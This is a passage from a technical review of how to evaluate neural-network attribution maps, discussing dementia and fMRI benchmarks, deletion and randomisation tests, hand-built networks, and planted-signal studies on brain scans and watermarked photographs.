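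*Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia* (Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues, 2024) makes three such comparisons. The researchers trained networks to distinguish structural brain scans of 854 patients with dementia from those of 854 healthy people, matched for age, sex and scanning site. The networks were right about 85% of the time. The researchers then applied LRP, kept only the evidence for dementia, and averaged the maps of the 697 patients whom the networks had classified correctly. Their reference was a meta-analysis of 394 experiments from 124 articles.

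They used the same procedure to make three alternative maps. The first came from a network trained to tell men from women, the second from a network with random weights, and the third from the dementia network when given random noise in place of each scan. They compared all four maps with the reference using normalised cross-correlation, which has the same formula as Pearson correlation.

| Source of the LRP map | Correlation with the dementia reference |
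|---|---|
| Dementia network | 0.64 |
| Sex network | 0.41 |
| Network with random weights | 0.40 |
| Dementia network given noise | 0.12 |

A network that has learned nothing can reach a correlation of 0.4 with a map of dementia, which would look respectable in isolation. The dementia network's 0.64 is clearly better, but its margin over 0.41 is much smaller than its margin over zero or 0.12. The formula appears to include the whole image, so the empty space around the brain may have raised some of these correlations.

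Dice overlap supported the same conclusion. If two unrelated maps each mark the same share of voxels, their expected Dice score equals that share, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.05 as the share falls from half to a twentieth. Leonardsen and colleagues found that the overlap of all three alternative maps fell steadily as they raised the threshold, while the overlap of the dementia map levelled off.

Leonardsen and colleagues also covered the highest-scoring parts of each patient's scan with 20 cubes of noise, one after another, and recorded the dementia network's output. When they used the dementia maps to place the cubes, the predicted probability of dementia was on average 0.231 lower than at the start. With the sex network's maps, it was only 0.009 lower, even though those maps correlated with the reference at 0.41. They acknowledge that this test is somewhat circular, because a network's own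 maps should be the best guide to what changes its output.

Although the dementia maps scored well, the hippocampus, which similar studies often highlight, did not stand out in them. Leonardsen and colleagues think that the network may detect shrinkage from the gaps around a structure, and that LRP may not place the evidence in exactly the right voxels.

The main weakness of their comparison is that it includes only one score for each alternative. Another sex network or another set of random weights might have scored 0.3 or 0.5. Networks with random weights need no training, so a researcher could easily make 100 of them and report the range of scores.

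### The highest score a noisy reference allows

A reference contains noise as well as the true pattern, so even a perfect attribution map would not correlate with it at 1. Let T be the variance of the true pattern across voxels and E the variance of the noise. The correlation between the true pattern and the reference is

√(T / (T + E))

Splitting the participants into random halves gives an estimate of the full map's reliability, T/(T + E), even though T and E can't be observed separately. Each half has the same true pattern as the full map but twice the noise variance, so the two half-maps correlate at h = T/(T + 2E). Rearranging this gives T/(T + E) = 2h/(1 + h). If the halves correlate at 0.5, the reliability is 0.67 and the highest correlation to expect is √0.67 = 0.82. The corresponding limit for mutual information is 0.55 nats if the values are Gaussian.

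Noise in the attribution map lowers the limit further. If the map's reliability is 0.6, the expected correlation is at most √(0.67 × 0.6) = 0.63, even when the two true patterns are identical. The limit for the dementia study is unknown, but if it were 0.82, the network's score of 0.64 would be a little more than halfway from the sex network's score to that limit.

More participants raise the limit. Wang, Peng and colleagues treat the noise in a group average as negligible above about a hundred people, more than any dataset in the fMRI benchmark had. But more data remove only random noise. An error that affects everyone, such as a difference in the pictures people saw, appears in both halves and makes the reference look more reliable than it is. A map can also exceed the limit if it comes from the same scans as the reference, because the two may share some noise.

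### When does a difference between methods matter?

A researcher who finds that one attribution method scores 0.50 and another 0.46 can resample the participants, recompute both scores each time, and see whether the difference persists. A difference that persists may still be too small to matter to users of the maps.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ran an experiment with 200 people. Participants saw wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A curve belonged to class A if it contained a certain peak and to class B if it contained a valley, but random ups and downs of similar size made these hard to spot. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that supposedly determined the decision. Depending on the group, the highlighted region overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback,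 then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without it.

| Overlap with the true region | Average share of correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The drop from 85% to 70% overlap reduced accuracy by about 8 percentage points, but the drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. The effect of dropping from 100% to 85% was unclear, because the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. Poorer heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who did well. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, while nobody in the two lowest groups got more than 75%.

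People also misjudged how much they had understood. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw perfect heatmaps.

The experiment used a simple rule, one kind of error and artificial data, so its thresholds don't carry over to brain maps. It also had no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the poor heatmaps were useless or misleading. But the results suggest that improvements at the bottom of the scale may not help users, and that even a 15-point difference near the top can be hard to detect with about 50 people per group. The gap of 0.01 in Dice between Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM in the Alzheimer's study is far smaller than any difference Baer and colleagues tested.

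Neuroscientists may still care about differences that would not help someone predict a network's decisions. A shift of a few millimetres can move a peak from the amygdala to the hippocampus and change a study's conclusion, while barely affecting a correlation over 200,000 voxels.

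## Do tests on the model itself agree with an outside reference?

Researchers who have no reference map usually test an attribution method on the network itself. They remove the highest-scoring features and see how the output changes, or scramble the network and see how the map changes. When Thomas and colleagues removed voxels in the fMRI benchmark, the methods that did best were not the ones that matched the references. Some disagreement like this is legitimate, since a map can be faithful to the network without looking like a map of brain activity. But both tests also have faults. In a network whose correct map was known, one removal test ranked attribution methods in an order almost unrelated to the correct one.

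### Removing and restoring features

A deletion test on a photograph has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution scores.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels to zero, a few at a time, and record the network's probability for the original class after each step.
3. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed.
4. Compute the area under the curve.

If the map gives its highest ranks to the pixels that the network relies on, the probability drops quickly and the area is small. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels is removed. The area is 0.21. With a worse ranking, the probability might fall to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which gives an area of 0.51.

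An insertion test starts from a black or heavily blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the score curve is better. Deletion and insertion tests can rank different methods first. Nieradzik and colleagues show a photograph for which the top method in each test is a different variant of Integrated Gradients.

Even with perfect measurements, the tests would not always agree, because deletion measures which features the network needs and insertion measures which features are enough by themselves. Suppose a network outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂, both of which are 1, and ignores x₃. Restoring x₁ alone brings back the full output, so insertion gives the ranking x₁, x₂, x₃ the same score as the worse ranking x₁, x₃, x₂. Deletion gives them different scores, because the output stays at 1 until both x₁ and x₂ are removed. If the network instead outputs the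 smaller of the two values, removing x₁ alone eliminates the output, so only insertion distinguishes the rankings.

### Removal also makes the input strange

Ordinary photographs used to train a network don't have thousands of black pixels scattered across them. When pixels are blacked out, the network's output may fall because information has been lost or because the network reacts unpredictably to an unfamiliar image, and the deletion curve looks the same in both cases. Nieradzik and colleagues found that the probability fluctuated as they changed pixels, and suggest that a network may misclassify the altered pixels as another object.

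*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a medical example. A network correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, and still did when shown only some of the relevant areas. But when the researchers blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible, the network classified the scan as healthy. Its mistakes on masked scans were consistently biased towards "healthy".

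They measure this bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class for intact and for masked inputs. If it predicts "tumour" for half of the intact scans but a fifth of the masked ones, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of frequencies is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.19 nats. In a deletion test, masking almost anything would then lower the predicted probability of a tumour, so a poor map could score well on a tumour scan, and even a perfect map could score badly on a healthy one.

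### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to fill the gaps with something more realistic than zeros, such as a blurred copy of the image or content from a second model trained to complete images. Sridhar and colleagues point out that the more advanced versions are complicated and can introduce their own artefacts. If neighbouring voxels carry similar signals, a model that reconstructs a missing voxel from its neighbours also restores much of the information the test was meant to remove.

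Another option is to retrain the network. In a test called ROAR, the researcher removes the highest-ranked features from every example in the dataset, trains a new network on what is left, and records its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on inputs with these gaps, a fall in accuracy reflects lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs. But the researcher has to retrain for every attribution method and every share of removed features. Testing the nine methods in the fMRI benchmark at five shares, with ten networks for each combination, would mean training 450 networks.

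Retraining also changes what the test measures. In the earlier duplicate example, two voxels carried the same signal and the decoder used only x₁. A faithful map ranks x₁ first, and deleting x₁ ruins the original decoder's performance. But a retrained decoder switches to x₂ and loses nothing, so the faithful map appears to have failed. The test therefore measures where the data carry information that nothing else can replace, instead of which voxels the original decoder uses.

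Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, note that a blanked-out patch may still influence a network through its shape and position. A retrained network could learn to use these cues. For example, if an attribution map outlines a bird precisely, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole.

Nieradzik and colleagues avoid large gaps by using an adversarial attack, which changes every pixel slightly to mislead the network. They then undo the changes, starting with the highest-ranked pixels. When they compared 16 attribution methods on 15 combinations of datasets and networks, this test gave more consistent rankings than deletion or insertion, and SmoothGrad performed best.

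The attack moves each pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction lowers the correct class's score. This is essentially the alternative test suggested earlier for the fMRI benchmark. That test favours the absolute gradient, so the comparison isn't fully neutral, and one would expect a sensitivity analysis to win.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes much less computation than retraining. Without changing the network, they fit a linear adjustment to its class scores so that its prediction for a masked input matches its prediction for the intact one. With two classes, the adjustment has only six parameters. They report that it often did as well as retraining or better on medical images, text and tables. However, they fitted it on randomly masked inputs. A deletion test removes the features that a map ranks highest, so the adjustment may not correct deletion curves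 as well.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the randomisation checks. The check on the weights works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer from the output backwards.
3. Compute the map of the same image again.
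4. Measure how similar the two maps are.

In the label check, Adebayo and colleagues trained a second network on shuffled labels until its training accuracy exceeded 95%, then compared the two networks' maps for the same test images. If a map barely changes in either check, it is of little use for understanding what the network learned.

In experiments on photographs and small images of digits and clothes, the gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The failed maps closely resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which uses no network.

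The results for Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient depended on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues used four: Spearman correlation with the signs of the scores, Spearman correlation of the absolute scores, structural similarity, and the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the direction of edges in each part of a map. On a large image classifier, the signed Spearman correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The maps stayed similar by the other three measures. The outline of the bird in one photograph also remained visible after several rounds of randomisation.

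The measures disagree because random weights scramble the signs of the scores but leave the large scores in the same places. In the earlier example of two maps with scores of 3 or −3 in the same 20 voxels, the Spearman correlation is 0 with signed scores and 1 with absolute values. A researcher using signed scores would conclude that the map depends entirely on the weights, while one using absolute values would conclude that it hardly depends on them.

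Randomizing a model's weights can completely change a map's evidence for and against a class but leave the shape that a viewer notices, because that shape comes from the image. The result of a randomization check can therefore depend on whether the maps are compared with their signs or as absolute values. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) describe later work in which Integrated Gradients failed the check with absolute values and passed it with signs. They favour keeping the signs, which seems right for methods whose signs carry meaning.

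### Noise can pass for sensitivity

Binder and colleagues point out that a map of pure noise would pass the check perfectly, because two sets of noise have nothing in common. They prove that unrelated noise has the lowest expected structural similarity to the original map among maps with given average levels and non-negative covariance with the original. Gradients of deep ReLU networks fluctuate so sharply that they behave statistically like noise, which gives the plain gradient an advantage in the check.

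For correlation, the size of this advantage is easy to calculate. Suppose the noise-free maps before and after randomisation correlate at 0.6 because the image's structure is visible in both. If T is the variance of the noise-free pattern in each map and E is the variance of the independent noise added to it, the noisy maps correlate at 0.6 × T/(T + E). The last column gives the corresponding mutual information, assuming Gaussian values.

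| Noise variance as a multiple of pattern variance | Correlation before and after randomisation | Mutual information in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.223 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

In every row, the underlying pattern is equally insensitive to the weights, but a researcher who counts low mutual information as a pass would prefer the noisiest method.

This matters for the fMRI benchmark, where the randomisation checks relied on mutual information. The plain gradient got a "yes" in both checks, while SmoothGrad, which averages out much of the gradient's noise, got a "no" in both. These results are consistent with noise having helped the gradient. Noise is less likely to explain the good results of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps are usually smoother.

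The ten trained networks per dataset could be used to test whether a method's maps change because of randomisation. For each method, one could compute the mutual information between maps from two trained networks and compare it with the value for a trained and a random network. If the two values are equally low, the maps are inconsistent even between trained networks, and randomisation doesn't explain the change. Thomas and colleagues observed that attributions varied little across the networks, which suggests that most methods would be more consistent than this, but each method would still need to be checked.

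Binder and colleagues also question whether a faithful map should change completely when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers filter out a patch of grass, it can't affect the output, even when the layers above are random. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unaltered. When the team randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores stayed highly correlated with the originals and the explanation barely changed, as it should.

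Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence under random weights. For example, one of two equal-sized groups of units might be ten times as active as the other. Of the random draws in which the stronger group raises the next unit's input, the weaker group raises it by more in only about 3%. The fMRI benchmark avoids the problem of partly randomised networks because Thomas and colleagues compared trained networks with fully random ones.

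Binder and colleagues agree that explanations should depend on the network, but they advise using the randomisation check only as a yes-or-no test of whether the maps change at all. Ranking methods by the size of the change favours methods that produce noisy maps.

### The task can decide the verdict

The digit is the only thing in a picture of a handwritten digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. A method can then produce similar maps for both networks and be right each time. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this is why some methods appeared to fail such checks. They designed tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things.

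In one experiment, the researchers erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso, so the network had to ignore the baboon. The network reached about 77% accuracy. For this network, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso, while for a random network they highlighted both pictures.

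Guided Backpropagation therefore passed a check that it had failed on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld compared example maps by eye and gave no similarity scores, but one clear case is enough to show that the method can depend on the weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also concludes that a failed check may reflect a particular combination of method, network and task. Yona and Greenfeld add that if both methods can pass, the check is too weak a basis for choosing between them.

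The results for Guided Backpropagation support their scepticism. On photographs, Binder and colleagues found that it did badly in the weight check but clearly beat the gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients when they replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred ones. In the fMRI benchmark, by contrast, it did well in the randomisation checks and poorly when voxels were set to zero. The studies used different images, networks, similarity measures and ways of removing features, so it is impossible to tell which difference caused the reversal, but the results on both kinds of test depend on more than the attribution method.

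### Revised randomisation checks

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the check in two ways. One, Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for "model parameter randomisation test"), averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it. The structural similarity between maps before and after randomisation then rose strongly for gradient-based methods and hardly at all for Guided Backpropagation, which supports Binder and colleagues' account. The largest gap between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

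Efficient MPRT does away with similarity measures. It sorts the scores of a map into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, and reports how much the entropy rises when all the weights become random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The idea is that a random network has nothing definite to explain, so its map should look more disordered. Scoring maps on this basis changed the rankings considerably, moving Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. A control map of random numbers scored lower than in the original check, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP scored even lower.

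Entropy has a limitation too, because a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If randomisation moved every high score to a different part of the image without changing the set of values, the result would be 0 even though the map would be entirely different.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the checks are by testing whether the results stay stable under trivial disturbances and change under serious ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original check scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of attribution methods. In every combination, at least one of the revised checks scored higher, but often only slightly, and the highest score was 0.74. The maps from every attribution method they tested changed to some degree under randomisation, so every method passed the yes-or-no version of the check.

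### Networks whose workings are known

A better way to judge these tests is to apply them where the correct map is known. Rao and colleagues partly achieve this by arranging four photographs in a grid and cutting the network's connections so that each class score can depend on only one of them. Any attribution to the other three is then wrong. They place two pictures of the same class in opposite corners, which exposes methods that highlight anything resembling the class. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM highlights a butterfly that could not have affected the score. However, the set-up can't show whether a method finds the right pixels within the one photograph that can affect the score.

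*AttributionLab* goes further and sets every weight by hand. A small experiment shows why training on designed data isn't enough. The researchers trained a network on two images, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did when shown only the shapes near the edge. With only the central shapes, it was right half the time, no better than guessing. A reference that marked both shapes as important would therefore have been wrong for this network.

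In the main hand-built network, the task is to name the most common colour in an image of four coloured patches on a dark grey background. The network detects each colour, counts its pixels and compares the totals. The correct map is therefore known exactly. Pixels of the winning colour support the answer, pixels of the other three colours weigh against it, and the background doesn't matter.

The researchers then gave the network a weakness that trained networks have. They added units that respond to any colour outside the designed set and connected them at random to the part that does the counting. The deletion and insertion tests used black for missing pixels, as is standard. Black looks almost the same as the dark grey background, but it was outside the designed set, so each removed pixel could activate the added units and disturb the count.

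They ranked eight attribution methods by how well their maps matched the pixels of the winning colour, using F1, a version of the Dice score for continuous values. They then ranked the same methods with insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N. In Sensitivity-N, the researcher replaces N randomly chosen pixels, repeats this many times, and correlates the change in the output with the total attribution of the replaced pixels. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each test's ranking and the ranking by F1.

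| Setting | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network reacts to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Network ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Counting white pixels on black | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last row comes from a simpler network that counts white pixels and returns the remainder after division by 30. Black is the true background in this task, so blackening a pixel removes it and changes nothing else. The researchers also adapted the tests to record whether each single pixel changed the result. Under these conditions, the tests recovered the true ranking of 11 methods almost perfectly. In the colour task, insertion agreed only moderately with the truth even when the network ignored unfamiliar colours, so unfamiliar inputs were not the only problem.

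The exact figures in the first row are doubtful, because the rankings printed in the appendix for that setting give correlations of −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02, not 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65. With eight methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of the printed or recalculated values in that row is clearly different from zero. With either set of values, the removal tests were a poor guide to the truth in this network. How poor they are for trained networks depends on how strongly those networks react to unfamiliar inputs. The researchers had to choose the strength of that reaction for their own network.

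In the printed rankings, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline came first in both deletion and insertion but seventh of eight when compared with the correct map. Both the baseline and the tests wrongly used black to represent a missing feature. Integrated Gradients matched the correct map much better when its baseline was the true background. The fMRI benchmark raised the same concern about a baseline that matches the test.

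## What do tests with a planted signal show?

*AttributionLab* used a network whose weights were all set by hand, so the correct map was known. A planted signal makes a similar test possible with an ordinary trained network. The experimenter arranges the data so that only one part of the input carries information about the target. A network that predicts the target better than chance must be using that part.

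Information may still have leaked into the rest of the input. To rule this out, the experimenter has to remove the planted region, train a new network on what is left and check that its accuracy collapses. This check can't detect suppressors. In the earlier two-voxel example, removing the voxel with the signal leaves only the disturbance, from which no network can recover the signal. Accuracy would collapse even though the original decoder relied on both voxels.

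Two recent studies with planted signals reached seemingly opposite conclusions. In one, the best maps followed the signal from one part of the brain to another, while in the other, the maps hardly depended on what the network had learned.

### Planting a signal without changing the scans

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, used structural brain scans of 45,760 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They chose prediction targets whose location in the brain they knew, and added nothing to the scans. The first ten targets were measurements of single structures, such as the volume of the left hippocampus.

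The raw measurements would not have worked, because brain structures vary together. A network could estimate the volume of the hippocampus from the size of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, and a map that marked the ventricles would then be right. The researchers therefore removed the shared variation from each target:

1. Collect 99 measurements of structures below the cortex, or 444 of the cortex, leaving out everything about the target structure.
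2. Summarise them by principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in which the measurements vary together across people.
3. Predict the target from these components by linear regression.
4. Keep only the difference between the actual and the predicted value.

If the rest of someone's brain predicts a hippocampus of 4.0 cm³ and the real one measures 4.2 cm³, the corrected value is 0.2 cm³. The number of components ranged from 15 for the brain stem to 425 for the area of one cortical fold. The researchers chose each number by eye to best confine the correlated voxels to the right structure.

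Networks could still learn the corrected targets, explaining between 27% and 88% of the variance. When the researchers blanked out the target structure and trained new networks, the explained variance fell to 4% or less for nine of the ten targets. For the brain stem, it fell only from 77% to 31%, so the rest of the scan still contained considerable information about that target.

Siegel and colleagues blanked out a margin around each structure, but they give its width as 2 mm in one place and 20 mm in another. A 2 mm margin increases the volume of a sphere with a 1 cm radius by 73%, while a 20 mm margin makes it 27 times as large. With the wider margin, the collapse in accuracy would show only that the signal was in the structure or within 2 cm of it.

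The other three stages were closer to medical practice. For two "artificial diseases", the researchers labelled people as patients if they had a high value for one corrected measurement and a low value for another, and left out people near the middle. About a quarter of the rest were patients, so labelling everyone healthy would be correct about 75% of the time. Using only one of the two measurements would not improve on this, because a person who meets one criterion is a patient only about half the time. The networks reached 83% and 80% accuracy, so they must have used both regions.

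In the next stage, networks predicted the total volume of white-matter lesions, small areas of damage that become common with age. The reference was an outline of each person's own lesions. In the last stage, networks predicted people's ages. Nobody knows where the signal for age lies, so the researchers compared the 17 highest-ranked regions in each map with 17 regions from a meta-analysis. Choosing 17 regions at random from their list of 101 would match about three of those in the meta-analysis. This stage has no planted signal and is only as reliable as any other comparison with published findings.

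### Which methods found the target?

For the single-structure targets, Siegel and colleagues counted a hit if the right structure was among the three highest-ranked regions in a person's map. A random ranking would achieve this at most 3% of the time. They counted a false alarm if scores more than 2 cm away from the structure exceeded the 99th percentile of the scores within that distance. These are the results for the last-layer version of Grad-CAM and one common version of LRP:

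| Target | Hits, SmoothGrad | Hits, Grad-CAM | False alarms, SmoothGrad | False alarms, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 99% | 71% | 1% | 28% |
| Putamen, brightness | 99% | 0% | 1% | 48% |
| Caudate, volume | 100% | 84% | 0% | 53% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 99% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 99% | 0% | 4% | 98% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 100% | 14% | 22% | 83% |
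| Orbital gyrus, area | 99% | 68% | 5% | 32% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 99% | 61% | 2% | 22% |

SmoothGrad found each of the eight targets almost every time. Grad-CAM usually found four of them and nearly always missed the other four. Its maps are coarse, but taking them from earlier layers with finer resolution did not solve the problem. One earlier layer raised the hit rate for the hippocampus to 65% but lowered it for the caudate to 8%. A user could not have known in advance which targets Grad-CAM would find, although the researchers' phrase "consistently failed" is too strong.

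Changing only LRP's first-layer rule reduced false alarms for all eight targets, for example from 28% to 11% for the pallidum. Input×Gradient, which is equivalent to the simplest form of LRP, performed well. The false alarms therefore come from particular rules, as Siegel and colleagues also conclude. They suspect that rules tuned on photographs shift the scores towards high-contrast borders, such as the edges of the ventricles.

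DeepLift also did well here, but in the fMRI benchmark DeepLift and Input×Gradient matched the references poorly, while SmoothGrad matched them well. The scoring may explain the difference. A method loses points against a GLM map if it marks only part of a cluster, whereas here a few high scores anywhere in the right structure counted as a hit.

Siegel and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad over these two methods mainly because it needs no baseline. They object that Input×Gradient compares each voxel with zero, which in a brain scan represents tissue outside the brain. But they standardised the scans with a mean of 233 and a standard deviation of 414, so an original value of 0 became −0.56, and an input of zero now corresponds to average brightness. Their objection therefore seems weaker than they suggest.

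They also applied the methods to 7,769 photographs with the main object outlined. The ranking of the methods roughly reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM doing well and SmoothGrad comparatively badly. The researchers conclude that LRP and Grad-CAM suit photographs but do not transfer to brain scans.

That may be true, but an outlined object is not a planted signal, because the network may also use the background. The researchers also treated negative scores differently, discarding them for photographs and taking absolute values for brain scans. The charts that show the reversal also rescale each row to give the best method 1 and the worst 0, so a gap between 0.50 and 0.46 looks the same as one between 0.9 and 0.1.

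### Did the scoring favour SmoothGrad?

In every stage except brain age, the main score was relevance mass accuracy, the share of the attribution that falls inside the target region. Before computing it, Siegel and colleagues took absolute values, blurred each map by 4 mm, and set everything below the map's 99th percentile to zero. They also enlarged the masks by 2 mm, except for the lesions. Absolute values make sense here because the masks don't distinguish positive from negative attribution. Blurring mainly helps speckled maps, such as those made from gradients.

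The cut at the 99th percentile can greatly change a score. Suppose a map has 10,000 voxels, with an attribution of 10 in each of the 100 target voxels and 1 everywhere else. The target contains 1,000/10,900, or 9%, of the attribution before the cut and 100% after it. The reported scores therefore depend on where a map's peaks are, and a map can score well even if most of its attribution is spread thinly over the rest of the brain.

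The researchers tried cuts at several levels, from none to the 99th percentile, and chose the 99th because it gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. They then gave each method its best cut for each task, and the ranking stayed the same, so the chosen cut did not put LRP or Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. This check does not show how the methods would rank without a cut, because the best cut was nearly always the 99th percentile. The ranking also held for a second type of network.

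More fundamentally, it is unclear whether the networks should have used only the target structure. Suppose the volume of the hippocampus is g + l, where g reflects overall brain size, l is specific to the hippocampus, and the two are independent with equal variance. Correcting for brain size leaves l as the target. A network that uses only the hippocampus has access to g + l and can explain at most half of the variance in l. A network that also estimates g from the rest of the brain can subtract it and explain all of the variance, so the correction makes the rest of the brain a suppressor variable.

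Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement and argue that a medical explanation should prioritize regions directly related to the target. That aim is defensible, but it conflicts with their statement that any attribution outside the target region is an error of the method. SmoothGrad's clean maps could mean that the networks made little use of other regions, or that they used the whole brain a little, but too diffusely to show in the maps' peaks.

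Some of LRP's false alarms may therefore be less wrong than they look. For most targets, at least 90% of the voxels that correlated significantly with the corrected measurement were inside the enlarged mask, but this fell to 60% for the postcentral gyrus and 52% for the insular gyrus, the two targets for which LRP had the most false alarms. But for the pallidum, every significant voxel was inside the mask, and LRP still had false alarms in 28% of cases, compared with 1% for SmoothGrad. Suppressors could in principle explain some of these false alarms too, but they could not explain why one standard set of LRP rules produced so many more than another.

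### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues varied whether the same planted feature, a translucent watermark, was linked to the class. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped predict the class. In the balanced set, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it could not predict the class by itself. The third set had no watermarks.

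The networks trained on confounded data learned to use the watermark. Given a random dog image and a random cat image, they gave the dog the higher "dog" score 92% of the time when the watermark was still a clue, but only 79% of the time when it wasn't. The networks trained on balanced data stayed at about 89% on every test set.

The researchers then computed attributions for each network's output on the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute attribution per pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark. It rose to about 2 with the watermark, whichever training set they had used. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 means it received about 24% of the attribution.

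| Method | Variation explained by the watermark being present | Explained by training, confounded or balanced | Explained by training, all three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 54% | 3% | 15% |

(Deconvolution is an older relative of Guided Backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP averages gradients between the input and one or more baselines.)

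The scores were almost the same whether the watermark was a clue or a distraction in training, so a user could not have used them to recognise the networks that relied on it. Training explains a larger share of the variation in scores when networks that had never seen a watermark are included, because the watermark received the most attribution in those networks. An edge filter produced similar maps without any network.

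A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Brighter images led to more attribution for lightness regardless of what the network had learned, except with Deconvolution. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous a feature is in the test image and depend little on the network.

If the watermark affects all three kinds of network, a faithful map should mark it in each. A network trained on balanced data may use the watermark as a suppressor, to recover the part of the animal underneath. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked photographs, so the watermark affected them too.

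Taking absolute values may also have hidden whether the watermark was a clue or a distraction. Suppose the watermark adds 3 to the "dog" score in every image for one network, while for another it adds 3 in half of the images and subtracts 3 in the rest. The absolute scores are identical, but the signed scores average 3 for the first network and 0 for the second. Repeating the analysis with signed scores would show whether the maps contain information that the researchers discarded.

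Clark and colleagues also inverted the colour code, giving dark pixels high numbers and bright ones low numbers without changing the pictures themselves. With Gradient SHAP and LRP's epsilon rule, the bright watermark then received less attribution than the same area without it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for networks whose training images included watermarks. This largely follows from the formulas. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero compares each pixel with black under the usual code and with white under the inverted one, and a bright watermark differs much less from white than from black. The result still matters because users rarely consider that the colour code determines the baseline.

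### Do the two studies conflict?

SmoothGrad, which did best on the brain scans, was not among the five methods tested on watermarks. The results for LRP's alpha-beta rule were consistent across the studies. In the watermark study, it followed edges even after the colours were inverted. On the brain scans, it marked unrelated structures but did comparatively well for the ventricles, which have sharp borders.

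However, Siegel and colleagues' results for SmoothGrad show that conspicuous features do not determine attribution regardless of the network. The single-structure networks all received the same kind of scan, with the same bright and dark structures, and only the target changed. SmoothGrad's peaks moved with the target, from the caudate to the insula to the orbital gyrus, and the target could only have affected the maps through the network.

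The results for Integrated Gradients are harder to interpret. It behaved much like the other methods in the watermark study, but the closely related methods Input×Gradient and DeepLift did well on the brain scans. The brain-scan networks also had to differ more from each other than the watermark networks did. Measuring the caudate requires different information from measuring the insula, whereas all the watermark networks had to recognise cats and dogs, so they could treat the watermark differently while responding to most of the image in the same way. Running SmoothGrad on the watermarked photographs, and comparing the maps with and without their signs, would directly test how much of the conflict is real.

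### Smaller tests in which every feature is known

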